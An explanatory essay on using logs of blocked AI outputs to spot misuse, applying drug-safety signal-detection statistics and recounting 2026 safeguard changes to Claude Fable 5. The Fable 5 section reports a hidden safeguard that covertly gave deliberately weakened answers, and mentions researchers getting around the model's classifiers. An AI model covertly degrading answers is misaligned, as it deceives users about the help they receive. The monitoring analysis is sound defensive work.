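# Using records of blocked AI outputs to detect harm: lessons from drug-safety reporting

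## What a block log records, and how drug-safety reporting works

Companies that run AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT use safeguards that stop some user requests and some model outputs. A *block* is any event in which a safeguard stops, replaces or reroutes a model's answer or action. Each block leaves a record, and these records form a *block log*. The log could help a company notice a new kind of misuse, or a fault in a model, before anyone outside the company complains. It could also mislead the company badly, because the number of blocks depends on the filters as well as on what users do.

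Drug regulators have a similar problem. They collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine caused harm, and they must decide which to investigate even though the reports are incomplete and sometimes mistaken. Monitoring medicines after they go on sale is called *pharmacovigilance*. Researchers in this field have developed methods for finding patterns in poor data and learned a good deal about how such data can lead to wrong conclusions. Both the methods and the knowledge may apply to block logs.

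### One request on its way through the safeguards

Suppose a programmer uploads the source code of a web server and asks a model for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in the server to break in. No one can tell from the request whether the programmer is testing the server for its owner or planning an attack.

Developers put several imperfect safeguards in a row, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, call this defence-in-depth. They say a company can monitor the user's input, the model's internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the output.

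The input check comes first. A *safety classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system, scores the request and can trigger a block. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs its classifiers over everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, that includes files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can set off a block. If the exploit request does so, the programmer's software receives a short structured record. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the fields:

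- the model
- a marker that the response ended in a refusal
- the policy category, here "cyber"
- a sentence of explanation
- the amount of text that went in and came out, in tokens (the word fragments that models process)

The category stays empty when a block fits none of the named policy areas.

The company's own log presumably holds more than this customer's copy, including at least a time and an account. For monitoring, it would also need to record the product and the classifier version, since a new version can change the number of blocks by itself. The customer's copy doesn't record that version, the classifier's score, or where the offending text appeared, so the programmer cannot tell whether the question or the uploaded code triggered the block. No copy includes the model's answer, because the model never wrote one, so nobody learns whether it would have helped.

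If the classifier lets a request through, the model may still decline it in its own words, which is a *refusal* in the narrow sense. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, but customers see both labeled "refusal" and can tell them apart only by the category field. If that field is empty, they can't tell which occurred. This ambiguity is unfortunate because a refusal, unlike an input block, is evidence about the model, which read the request and turned it down. If the model gives a partial answer, explaining the flaw but leaving out the code, the log entry probably looks like that of any other successful reply.

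If the model does start writing the exploit, an output check can cut it off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that do this while the text is still reaching the user. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, also classifies prompts and answers, and assigns each harm a severity level. A block partway through the answer could preserve the best evidence, the opening lines of the harmful text. But Anthropic tells customers to discard any partial output, so this evidence survives only if Anthropic stores it.

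Some blocks end the exchange. In others, the company passes the request to a less capable model, called a *fallback*, which answers the programmer instead. The record then lists both models and the category that caused the switch. For about an hour, Anthropic's system can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns are not marked as switched, because no classifier stopped them, although the usage figures still show which model answered. One recorded block may therefore represent a single risky question or many.

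Review can continue after a conversation ends. Automated systems go through stored conversations and mark some with a *flag*, which need not block anything. Conversations are stored because some misuse is invisible in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. For the company's most capable models, its *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and outputs. Anthropic staff can read stored conversations only through a controlled route, for instance after a flag.

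How much text survives depends on the customer's contract:

| Arrangement | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer accounts | Text of flagged chats for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Classifier results, but generally no text |
| OpenAI, business default | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs, usually for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Alert category and severity, but no text |

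The consumer periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and they mean that a score may exist for up to five years without the text it rates. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for some business customers, Anthropic keeps no text except to meet legal duties and combat misuse. The 30-day default is the one OpenAI describes for its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the newer Private Safety Processing as a way to find patterns across interactions without giving employees access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The difference is smaller than that headline suggests, since Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary exemption from the rule.

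A few cases end in a full investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company presents these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse, so they are useful for learning what attackers try but not for estimating how often they try it.

The last step is to ban the account. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. This increase does not establish an eightfold rise in misuse, because users can also lose an account for breaking other rules, including the policy on which countries the service supports.

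Appeals are a partial check on the bans. In the earlier period users filed 52,000 appeals and won 1,700, about one in thirty. For the later period, *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, about one in ten. The success rate tripled, although the article concludes that appealing is close to pointless. The increase might mean more mistaken bans or more generous reviewers. In both periods users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, so the reversals are very weak evidence of how many of the other bans were mistakes.

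### What a block can indicate

A block of the exploit request could mean that the programmer attempted misuse, that the model was about to produce something harmful, or that the filter mistakenly stopped a harmless exchange (a *false positive*).

Misuse and model failure can occur separately. If a burglar asks for an exploit and the model would have declined anyway, there is attempted misuse but no model failure. OpenAI gives an example of model failure without misuse, in which an AI agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The position of a block helps a little in distinguishing misuse from model failure. An input block is evidence only about the request, while a block in the middle of an answer is evidence that the model had begun to comply, though either block can be a mistake.

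Bricken and colleagues describe the filters on one Anthropic model as deliberately conservative, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic charges for a request that it blocks before any output if the category is biology, the development of competing AI models, or the extraction of a model's reasoning, saying that it measures few false positives in these categories. It does not charge if the category is "cyber". A "cyber" block is therefore probably more likely than a "bio" block to have affected someone with a legitimate purpose, though the billing rules do not include false-positive rates.

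None of this can classify an individual record. If the record keeps only a category and a severity level, the security tester and the burglar look identical. To tell them apart, someone has to read the exchange and perhaps find out who the programmer works for.

### From a pile of reports to a warning

Before approval, medicines are tested on far fewer people than will later take them. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a three in four chance of seeing no cases. Trials can also easily miss effects that appear late or only in combination with another drug. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, regard early detection of rare, unexpected or delayed reactions as the main purpose of analysing reports after approval.

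Drug-safety reporting starts with the *spontaneous report*, which a doctor, patient or company sends in when they suspect a side effect, without any systematic search for cases. Each report links a suspected reaction in one patient to one or more medicines. It has coded fields, with reactions in a standard vocabulary, and a free-text narrative that can cover the patient's medical history, the order of events and any tests. Follow-up reports may add to the case later. In 2025, the European Union's database, EudraVigilance, received 1,765,581 reports of all kinds on medicines in use, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). These concerned only about 1.13 million separate cases, so even in drug-safety data, counting records does not give the number of events.

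A million cases are too many to investigate one by one, so computers screen the database for *disproportionality*, which means that a drug and a reaction appear together more often than the rest of the database predicts. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that this statistical result differs from a *signal*. A signal is information that suggests a new risk, or a new aspect of a known one, and makes it likely enough to be worth checking, but it does not prove harm.

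Before reviewers call the number a signal, they check whether the reaction is new, usually by looking at the drug's official product information, and whether the reports are of good quality. They judge quality by reading the narratives, which outside researchers often cannot do because narratives contain private details. The American database, for example, publishes its coded fields without the narratives. Someone who studies block logs after the text is gone would be in much the same position.

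Confirmed signals go to a European committee of experts, which can ask for more data, leave the drug under routine monitoring, or recommend a warning. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals, and the committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. National authorities had validated 27 of the 60, so not all of them came from the agency's 1,201, and 60 out of 1,201 is not a confirmation rate. Of the 60, 26 led to changes in product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

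One of the year's signals concerned clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors already knew could cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The reports pointed to a new aspect of that risk, which led to a letter to health professionals and new product information.

### Where the comparison holds

The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Drug safety | AI deployment |
|---|---|
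| Spontaneous report | Block |
| Drug | Model or product feature |
| Suspected side effect | Policy category, such as "cyber" |
| Doctor who reports | Classifier that triggers the block |

The last row is the weakest match. Doctors forget to report or are too busy, and publicity about a drug can remind them, but thousands of doctors don't change their habits on the same night. A company can retune a classifier for every user at once, so if blocks double the next morning, the users may have done nothing different. A classifier has the advantage that it isn't affected by fatigue. But while one doctor may catch a reaction that another misses, a classifier that fails to recognise a way of phrasing a harmful request fails for everyone who uses that phrasing, and the log has no record of those requests.

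An AI company is much better placed than a drug regulator to count how often its product is used. EudraVigilance holds reports of suspected reactions but no count of the patients who took a drug without trouble, which is one reason Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading disproportionality as a measure of risk. Calculating a rate requires a *denominator*, the total amount of use. A company that runs a model can count every request, so it can tell 50 blocks in a million requests from 50 in ten million. It still has to decide whether to count requests, conversations or people, and that choice changes the rate when one frustrated user resends the same question a dozen times.

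The remaining difference is that a side-effect report describes harm that has already happened, while a block may prevent the harm it records. A follow-up report can describe how the patient fared, but after a block the programmer might give up, reword the question, accept the fallback model's answer or go to another company, and the first company's log will often not show which. Reviewers then have no outcome to check the classifier's decision against. A better filter can also increase the number of blocks while reducing harm.

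## Rifabutin and uveitis: how to find an unusual pattern in a pile of reports

In the 1990s doctors gave the antibiotic rifabutin to people with advanced HIV to prevent a bacterial infection, and some of the patients developed uveitis. This is an inflammation of the eye that causes pain, redness and sometimes loss of vision, temporary or permanent, according to CDC's *Uveitis Associated with Rifabutin Therapy*, a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, gives the counts of spontaneous reports:

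| | Uveitis | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |

Uveitis accounts for 74.5% of the rifabutin reports and about 0.13% of the reports on other drugs. The first share divided by the second is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which here is 586. A PRR of 1 would mean that uveitis was equally common in both groups of reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed the measure on the Yellow Card database, the UK's collection of spontaneous reports.

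The statistic points to a real side effect here. *Drug-induced uveitis*, a medical review, rates rifabutin as a "definite" cause. But doctors had learned this mainly from series of individual cases in the early to mid-1990s, so the example demonstrates the method on a known reaction. A table with one row for rifabutin also can't show the effect of other drugs taken with it. In one series, all seven patients were taking two other drugs with rifabutin, and an interaction between the drugs may have contributed to the uveitis.

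The 14 reports about other reactions affect the PRR as much as the 41 about uveitis. If doctors had also sent in 1,000 reports of nausea with rifabutin, the PRR would fall from 586 to about 31, even though just as many patients would have had uveitis. A PRR of 31 is still very high, so the conclusion about rifabutin would hold. With a weaker signal, extra reports of other reactions can reverse the conclusion, as in the invented block log below.

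### Four measures of the same excess

Call the four inner cells of the table *a* (41), *b* (14), *c* (754) and *d* (591,958), and their sum *N*. Then:

PRR = (a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d))

Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4 for a statistical alert. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chi-square would exceed 4 by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The chi-square for rifabutin and uveitis is 22,740.

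The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. Among rifabutin reports, the odds of uveitis are 41 to 14.

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = ad ÷ bc

For rifabutin this comes to about 2,300, four times the PRR. The two measures diverge this much only when the reaction makes up a large part of a drug's reports. If it makes up 1% or 3%, they are nearly equal. To see how much chance could have moved the ROR, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval, for which *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the standard formula: divide and multiply the ROR by

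exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

The rifabutin interval runs from roughly 1,250 to 4,240. Its width depends mostly on the smallest cell, which holds 14 reports, so half a million background reports do little to narrow it. An alert usually requires at least three reports and an interval whose lower end exceeds 1.

The other two measures start from an *expected count*, E, which is the number of reports the pair would have if drug and reaction were independent:

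E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ N

MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a set of slides from the UK medicines regulator, has a simple example. In a database of 100 cases, 20 concern paracetamol and 10 concern rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. A fifth of the 10 should involve paracetamol by chance, so the expected count is 2. If the database holds 8 such cases, the observed count is four times the expected one. The *information component* (IC) expresses this ratio as a power of two:

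IC = log₂(O ÷ E)

Here O is the observed count, *a*. An IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. The paracetamol example has an IC of 2. Rifabutin and uveitis have an expected count of 0.074 and an IC of 9.1.

These ratios become unreliable when the expected count is tiny. Grieve compares a single report where 0.01 is expected with 100 reports where 1 is expected. Both have a ratio of 100, but the single report could be a coincidence or a typing error. A large database has many rare drugs and rare reactions, so sorting the pairs by ratio would fill the top of the list with pairs that have only one report.

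The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate toward "nothing unusual", and pulls harder when there is less data. In the version of the IC used in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, this takes only a small addition to both counts:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5))

Lower limit = IC − 3.3 ÷ √(O + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (O + 0.5)^1.5

An alert requires a lower limit above 0. Grieve's 100 reports have an IC of 6.1 and a lower limit of 5.7, while the single report has an IC of 1.6 and a lower limit of −2.2, so it causes no alert. With the same expected count of 0.01, it takes three reports to cause one. Shrinkage therefore delays the alert when the first one or two reports come from a new danger. A strong pattern still causes an alert. Rifabutin's IC drops from 9.1 to 6.2, but its lower limit is 5.7.

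The half in this formula is a fixed choice. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) instead estimates from the whole database how much to shrink. It assumes that each observed count varies randomly around λ × E, where λ is the pair's true ratio of observed to expected reports, and that the values of λ across all pairs follow a mixture of two gamma distributions. A gamma distribution is a flexible curve for positive numbers, and a mixture of two leaves room for a large group of unremarkable pairs and a smaller group with high ratios. The calculation has three steps:

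1. Fit the mixture to all the counts in the database at once.
2. Update it for each pair. A gamma distribution with parameters α and β becomes one with parameters α + O and β + E, so its average, (α + O) ÷ (β + E), moves toward O ÷ E as the data accumulate.
3. Take the geometric mean of the updated distribution, which is the exponential of the average of ln λ.

With a single gamma distribution whose parameters are both fixed at 0.5, the average in step 2 equals the ratio inside the shrunken IC. The usual alert criterion uses EB05, the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability.

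| Measure | Rifabutin and uveitis | Usual criterion for an alert | Who uses it, according to MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 586 | PRR ≥ 2, chi-square ≥ 4, at least 3 reports | formerly the UK |
| ROR | about 2,300 | lower 95% limit > 1, at least 3 reports | Netherlands, EudraVigilance |
| IC, shrunken | 6.2 | lower 95% limit > 0 | World Health Organization's monitoring centre |
| EBGM | needs the whole database | EB05 ≥ 2 | UK, US |

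These criteria are conventions, and regulators adjust them. For serious reactions to established medicines, the MHRA requires an EBGM of at least 2.5, an EB05 of at least 1.8 and at least three reports.

### How often the alerts are right

Evans and colleagues tried the PRR on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting in the UK. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 drug–reaction pairs met their criteria. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was meant to treat, and 17%, or about 82 pairs, needed further evaluation. The 70% is reassuring, since a method that finds known problems can presumably find unknown ones. But these percentages cover only the pairs that met the criteria, so they don't measure how many known side effects the PRR missed.

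To count the misses, researchers need a *reference set*, a list of pairs that they already know to be side effects, ideally with a second list of pairs that are not. *Retrofitting Vector Representations of Adverse Event Reporting Data to Structured Knowledge* (2020), for example, used one with 165 true pairs and 234 false ones. The set also needs dates, because if a regulator confirms a side effect in March, a test that includes reports from April measures how well the method detects a side effect that is already known. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 17,763 versions of official European product information to date the first appearance of each side effect, for a total of 110,823 pairs. An AI company that wanted to test its own methods on a past wave of misuse would also have to establish when its staff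 first noticed the problem, and discard every block recorded after that.

*Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on 69 drugs that the US regulator approved in 2015 and 2016. The test checked whether the IC raised an alert before a reaction appeared on the drug's label. It did so for 50.1% of the reactions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.250, which implies a specificity of about 75%, so the IC also raised an alert for about a quarter of the other drug-reaction pairs.

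Most pairs in a database are not side effects, so at these rates most alerts would be false. If 200 of 10,000 pairs were genuine, the IC would find 100 of them and raise about 2,450 false alerts. Only about one alert in 25 would be right. The true share could be somewhat higher, since some pairs counted as false may be side effects that nobody has confirmed yet.

Haguinet and colleagues also tested a more elaborate version, in which the estimate for one reaction draws on reports of similar ones. For instance, swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye have separate codes that lie far apart in the official vocabulary. This version found 57.0% of the side effects (1,332 of 2,337) and found them five months earlier on average. But it also raised more false alerts (its implied specificity was about 68%), and its overall score was essentially the same. A company could try something similar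 with related policy categories, such as payment fraud and identity theft, and should expect a similar trade-off.

Larger comparisons suggest that no choice among the standard formulas will avoid this trade-off. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (2015), Candore, Juhlin and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 220 products in seven databases. Performance depended strongly on the threshold for an alert and hardly at all on which statistic they used. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, fell over a product's lifetime with every method. It makes sense, then, to choose the statistic that staff find easiest to run and explain, and to spend the effort on setting the threshold.

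A stricter threshold is not always the best way to cut false alerts, though. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) studied four drugs in EudraVigilance. For each drug, 10% to 18% of the reported reaction terms triggered an alert. Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five removed 14% to 36% of the alerts, but also lost 5% to 20% of the known side effects that the looser rule had found.

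Changing the comparison group worked better. Patients who take diabetes drugs have symptoms of diabetes, which look like side effects when the drugs are compared with the whole database. When Grundmark and colleagues compared each drug only with others for the same type of disease, such false alerts fell by up to 63%, usually without any loss of known side effects. But when they compared drugs only within the same chemical class, the method failed. It no longer produced any correct alerts for metformin, the most common diabetes drug, presumably because its closest relatives have the same side effects. For block logs, this suggests comparing a coding assistant with other coding products, but not just with last year's version of itself, which may have the same fault.

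Somebody has to investigate each alert, and outside the regulatory agencies this often doesn't happen. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) collected 56 suspected new side effects that researchers had published on the basis of disproportionality. By June 2023 they could not find a study that confirmed any of them, and found one that pointed the other way. Most of the 56 are unresolved. Producing a ratio from a public database takes seconds, while a proper follow-up study takes far longer.

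### A false lead in an invented block log

Now suppose that an AI company launches a feature that drafts invoices and payment reminders. After some months the block log looks like this:

| | Blocks for payment fraud | All other blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice feature | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| All other features | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |

Fraud makes up 3% of the invoice feature's blocks and 1% of blocks elsewhere, so the PRR is 3.0, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 3.9. The ROR is 3.06. The expected count is 20.8, which gives an IC of about 1.5 with a lower limit of 1.1. Chi-square is above 70. The pair passes the usual criterion for each measure, and with 60 blocks, shrinkage hardly changes the estimates. An analyst with only this table could reasonably conclude that the feature attracts fraudsters.

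But the company also knows that it handled 20 million requests on the invoice feature and 180 million elsewhere. Fraud blocks therefore run at 3 per million requests on the invoice feature and 5.4 per million elsewhere, so the rate is 45% *lower* on the feature that triggered the alert. This difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.42 to 0.72.

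Both calculations are correct. They differ because the invoice feature has few blocks of any kind, 100 per million requests against 544 per million elsewhere. People writing invoices seldom ask about viruses or computer break-ins, so fraud makes up a large share of its few blocks, much as uveitis did among the 55 rifabutin reports.

The connection between the two measures is exact. Fraud's share of a feature's blocks equals its fraud blocks per request divided by all its blocks per request, because the number of requests cancels out. Hence:

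PRR = (ratio of fraud-block rates) ÷ (ratio of all-block rates)

In the example, this is 0.551 ÷ 0.184, or 3.0. A PRR above 1 can mean that fraud blocks are unusually frequent or that other blocks are unusually rare, and the block log alone is not enough to tell which.

### When to use shares and when to use rates

Even if the rate gives the better answer here, drug-safety researchers rely on shares, partly because they usually lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. A rate can also mislead them when they do have the denominator. Grieve points out that doctors report more about new drugs and drugs in the news, so reports per prescription can rise without any change in the drug's effects. If publicity doubles every kind of report on a drug, its shares and the PRR stay the same. Shares can still mislead when the publicity concerns one particular reaction, because then only that reaction's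 share goes up.

Retuning a filter can have the same effect on a block log. If a company makes its safety classifier stricter in every category for only one feature, that feature's blocks per request rise, but its PRR for fraud does not change.

The following table compares the invoice feature with two other invented features, each with 20 million requests. At the rates elsewhere, a feature of that size would have about 10,900 blocks, 109 of them for fraud.

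| Feature | All blocks | Fraud blocks | PRR | Ratio of fraud-block rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few blocks of other kinds (invoices) | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| Three times the usual blocks in every category | 32,700 | 327 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Three times the usual blocks for fraud only | 11,118 | 327 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The invoice feature and the fraud-only feature have almost the same PRR, although fraud blocks are more than five times as frequent on the fraud-only feature. The feature with extra blocks in every category has a PRR of exactly 1, so a company that screened only for disproportionality would miss it. Missing it could be harmless if a stricter filter explains the increase, but serious if a new group of users is attempting every kind of misuse at once.

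A company that wants to know how often its safeguards stop fraud on a feature should therefore use the rate. The PRR shows what is unusual about the mix of blocks on a feature, so it would be a sensible guide to which specialists should review them. For the invoice feature, those are the fraud specialists. The PRR is also useful when the strictness of the filters varies between features, and it may be all that an outside researcher can calculate if the company publishes totals of blocks but not of requests. When both numbers are available, reviewers should look at both.

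Neither measure shows how much fraud occurs, because the log contains only what a safeguard stopped. A fraudulent invoice looks much like an honest one, so the classifier may well miss more fraud on the invoice feature than on any other. In that case the low rate of 3 per million would be misleading, and the analyst who worried about the PRR would have been right to worry, but for the wrong reason.

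### What happens with thousands of comparisons

The invoice example has one feature and one category, but a real system would screen every combination. With 250 features and 40 policy categories, there are 10,000 pairs. Even if nothing unusual is happening, chance will push the lower end of the 95% interval above 1 for about 2.5% of those pairs, producing about 250 false alarms. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a weakness of the PRR and the ROR, which don't adjust for the number of pairs screened. Repeating the screen every week creates more chances for error.

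The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 pairs at 5%, a pair must have a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by luck) below 0.000005. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* applied this correction and also required more than 100 reports. Such rules produce short, reliable lists, but they are poor at finding problems early. The requirement for more than 100 reports would have excluded rifabutin, which had 41 reports of uveitis.

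The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict, because it allows some false alarms and limits their expected share of the alerts, for example to 5%. The analyst sorts the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each one a limit that rises with its rank. With 10,000 pairs, the limit is 0.000005 for the first pair and 0.0005 for the hundredth. The last pair whose p-value is within its limit becomes an alert, as does every pair before it. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* combined this method with all four of the measures above. If a company has reviewers to check the alerts, keeping the share of false ones tolerable is probably a better aim than having none.

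Tan and colleagues also describe a way to test all reactions to a drug together. For each reaction, the analyst calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the data fit an unusual reporting rate than an ordinary one. The analyst keeps the largest ratio, then uses a computer to generate many artificial sets of reports in which the drug has no unusual reactions, and finds the largest ratio in each. The largest ratio from the real reports counts as an alert only if it exceeds nearly all the artificial ones. This accounts for the analyst having searched for the most extreme result.

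They would also like analysts to rely less on dividing pairs into alerts and non-alerts. Two pairs can have the same estimated ratio of 1.5, but one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other with an interval from 1.45 to 1.65. The wide interval is compatible with a large problem or almost none, while the narrow one indicates a small but definite excess. A reviewer with time for only one pair might sensibly choose the one with the wide interval if the possible harm is severe.

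None of these corrections would have removed the invoice feature from the list. The probability of getting 60 fraud blocks by luck when about 20 are expected is less than one in a billion, so the pair passes even the Bonferroni test. Corrections for multiple testing guard against alerts that arise by chance, but the invoice alert has a systematic cause. Much of the noise in drug databases also has systematic causes. For bicalutamide, a prostate-cancer drug, Grundmark and colleagues found 95 alerts among 950 reaction terms, when chance alone would explain about 24 at most.

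The p-values assume that each record is a separate event, which is doubtful for blocks. Suppose every user who hits a block, on any feature, tries twelve times. The 60 fraud blocks then come from five people. The PRR is still 3.0, but its interval widens from 2.3–3.9 to about 1.2–7.3, and the pair no longer passes the Bonferroni test. Drug-safety analysts remove duplicate reports before they calculate anything. A company would similarly need to group blocks by account or conversation, though this would miss repeat attempts by someone who opens a new account each time.

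Splitting the data sometimes helps, but it always increases the number of tests. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises a large European research project, reports that calculating the statistics separately by patients' age and country of origin worked better than merging those groups into one adjusted figure. A company might similarly separate business customers from consumers, or one language from another. The MHRA analyses vaccines separately from other medicines, partly because a heavily reported product can hide signals for other products, an effect known as *masking*.

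The MHRA receives more than 1,000 reports each week and uses a statistical filter mainly to reduce the reviewers' workload, removing about 85% of drug–reaction pairs. Reports of deaths, reactions in children and certain alarming conditions still go to a reviewer whatever the ratio, and for new medicines under additional monitoring the EBGM is only a reference figure. An AI company could exempt its most serious categories in the same way, so that a person would read even a single blocked request for help with a biological weapon.

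## Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers: how changing a filter changes the count

The calculations for the invoice feature only make sense if the filter stays the same from one count to the next. But between June and September 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards at least four times for Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it offered to the general public that summer.

### Three months of changes

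Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of vetted users. Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

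Under one hidden safeguard, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers who found the passage in a 319-page document complained loudly, and within about a day the company apologised and promised visible fallbacks. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible filter, which therefore has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. If so, making the safeguard visible probably raised the count in two ways. Customers' records began to show these blocks, and the filter may have had to become broader. A spokesperson told Goldman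 that users might see more false positives for a while.

On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A chart of Fable 5's daily blocks would show none for the next two and a half weeks because the model was off, and a reader could mistake this for a period of unusually safe use.

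The model returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The mix of users probably changed a week later. Until 7 July, subscribers to most plans could use Fable 5 within their normal allowance; after that, they had to pay with usage credits. Those who kept using it may well have included a larger share of professional programmers. An analyst comparing early June with mid-July would therefore be comparing counts from different filters and probably different mixes of users.

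On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier, which had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, now mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the update to 6 August on its own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, the same model therefore had two biology filters, depending on where a customer bought access.

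Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, and 85% fewer for medical and biology questions. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* specifies that the 60% is an average per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the 85% covers harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology on both Fable 5 and 5.1. The 85% is therefore probably the August improvement reported again. Anyone who mistook it for a further cut would conclude that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 98% since the launch.

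### Safety margins and four kinds of cyber request

A company chooses the score above which its classifier blocks an exchange. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful exchanges and more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The classifier therefore also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

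The margin also offers some protection against people who trick the classifier, because a request that gets just past the boundary usually reaches only material inside the margin. Anthropic says the case behind the June suspension was of this kind, and that several weaker models could do the same work.

Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers are meant to distinguish:

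| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing exploits | block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
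| Benign use | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | allow; any block is probably a mistake |

A block in any of the four categories can appear in the log as just "cyber". The programmer's request for a working exploit belongs in the second row whether the server's owner hired them or they plan to steal from it, and Anthropic intends to block it in both cases.

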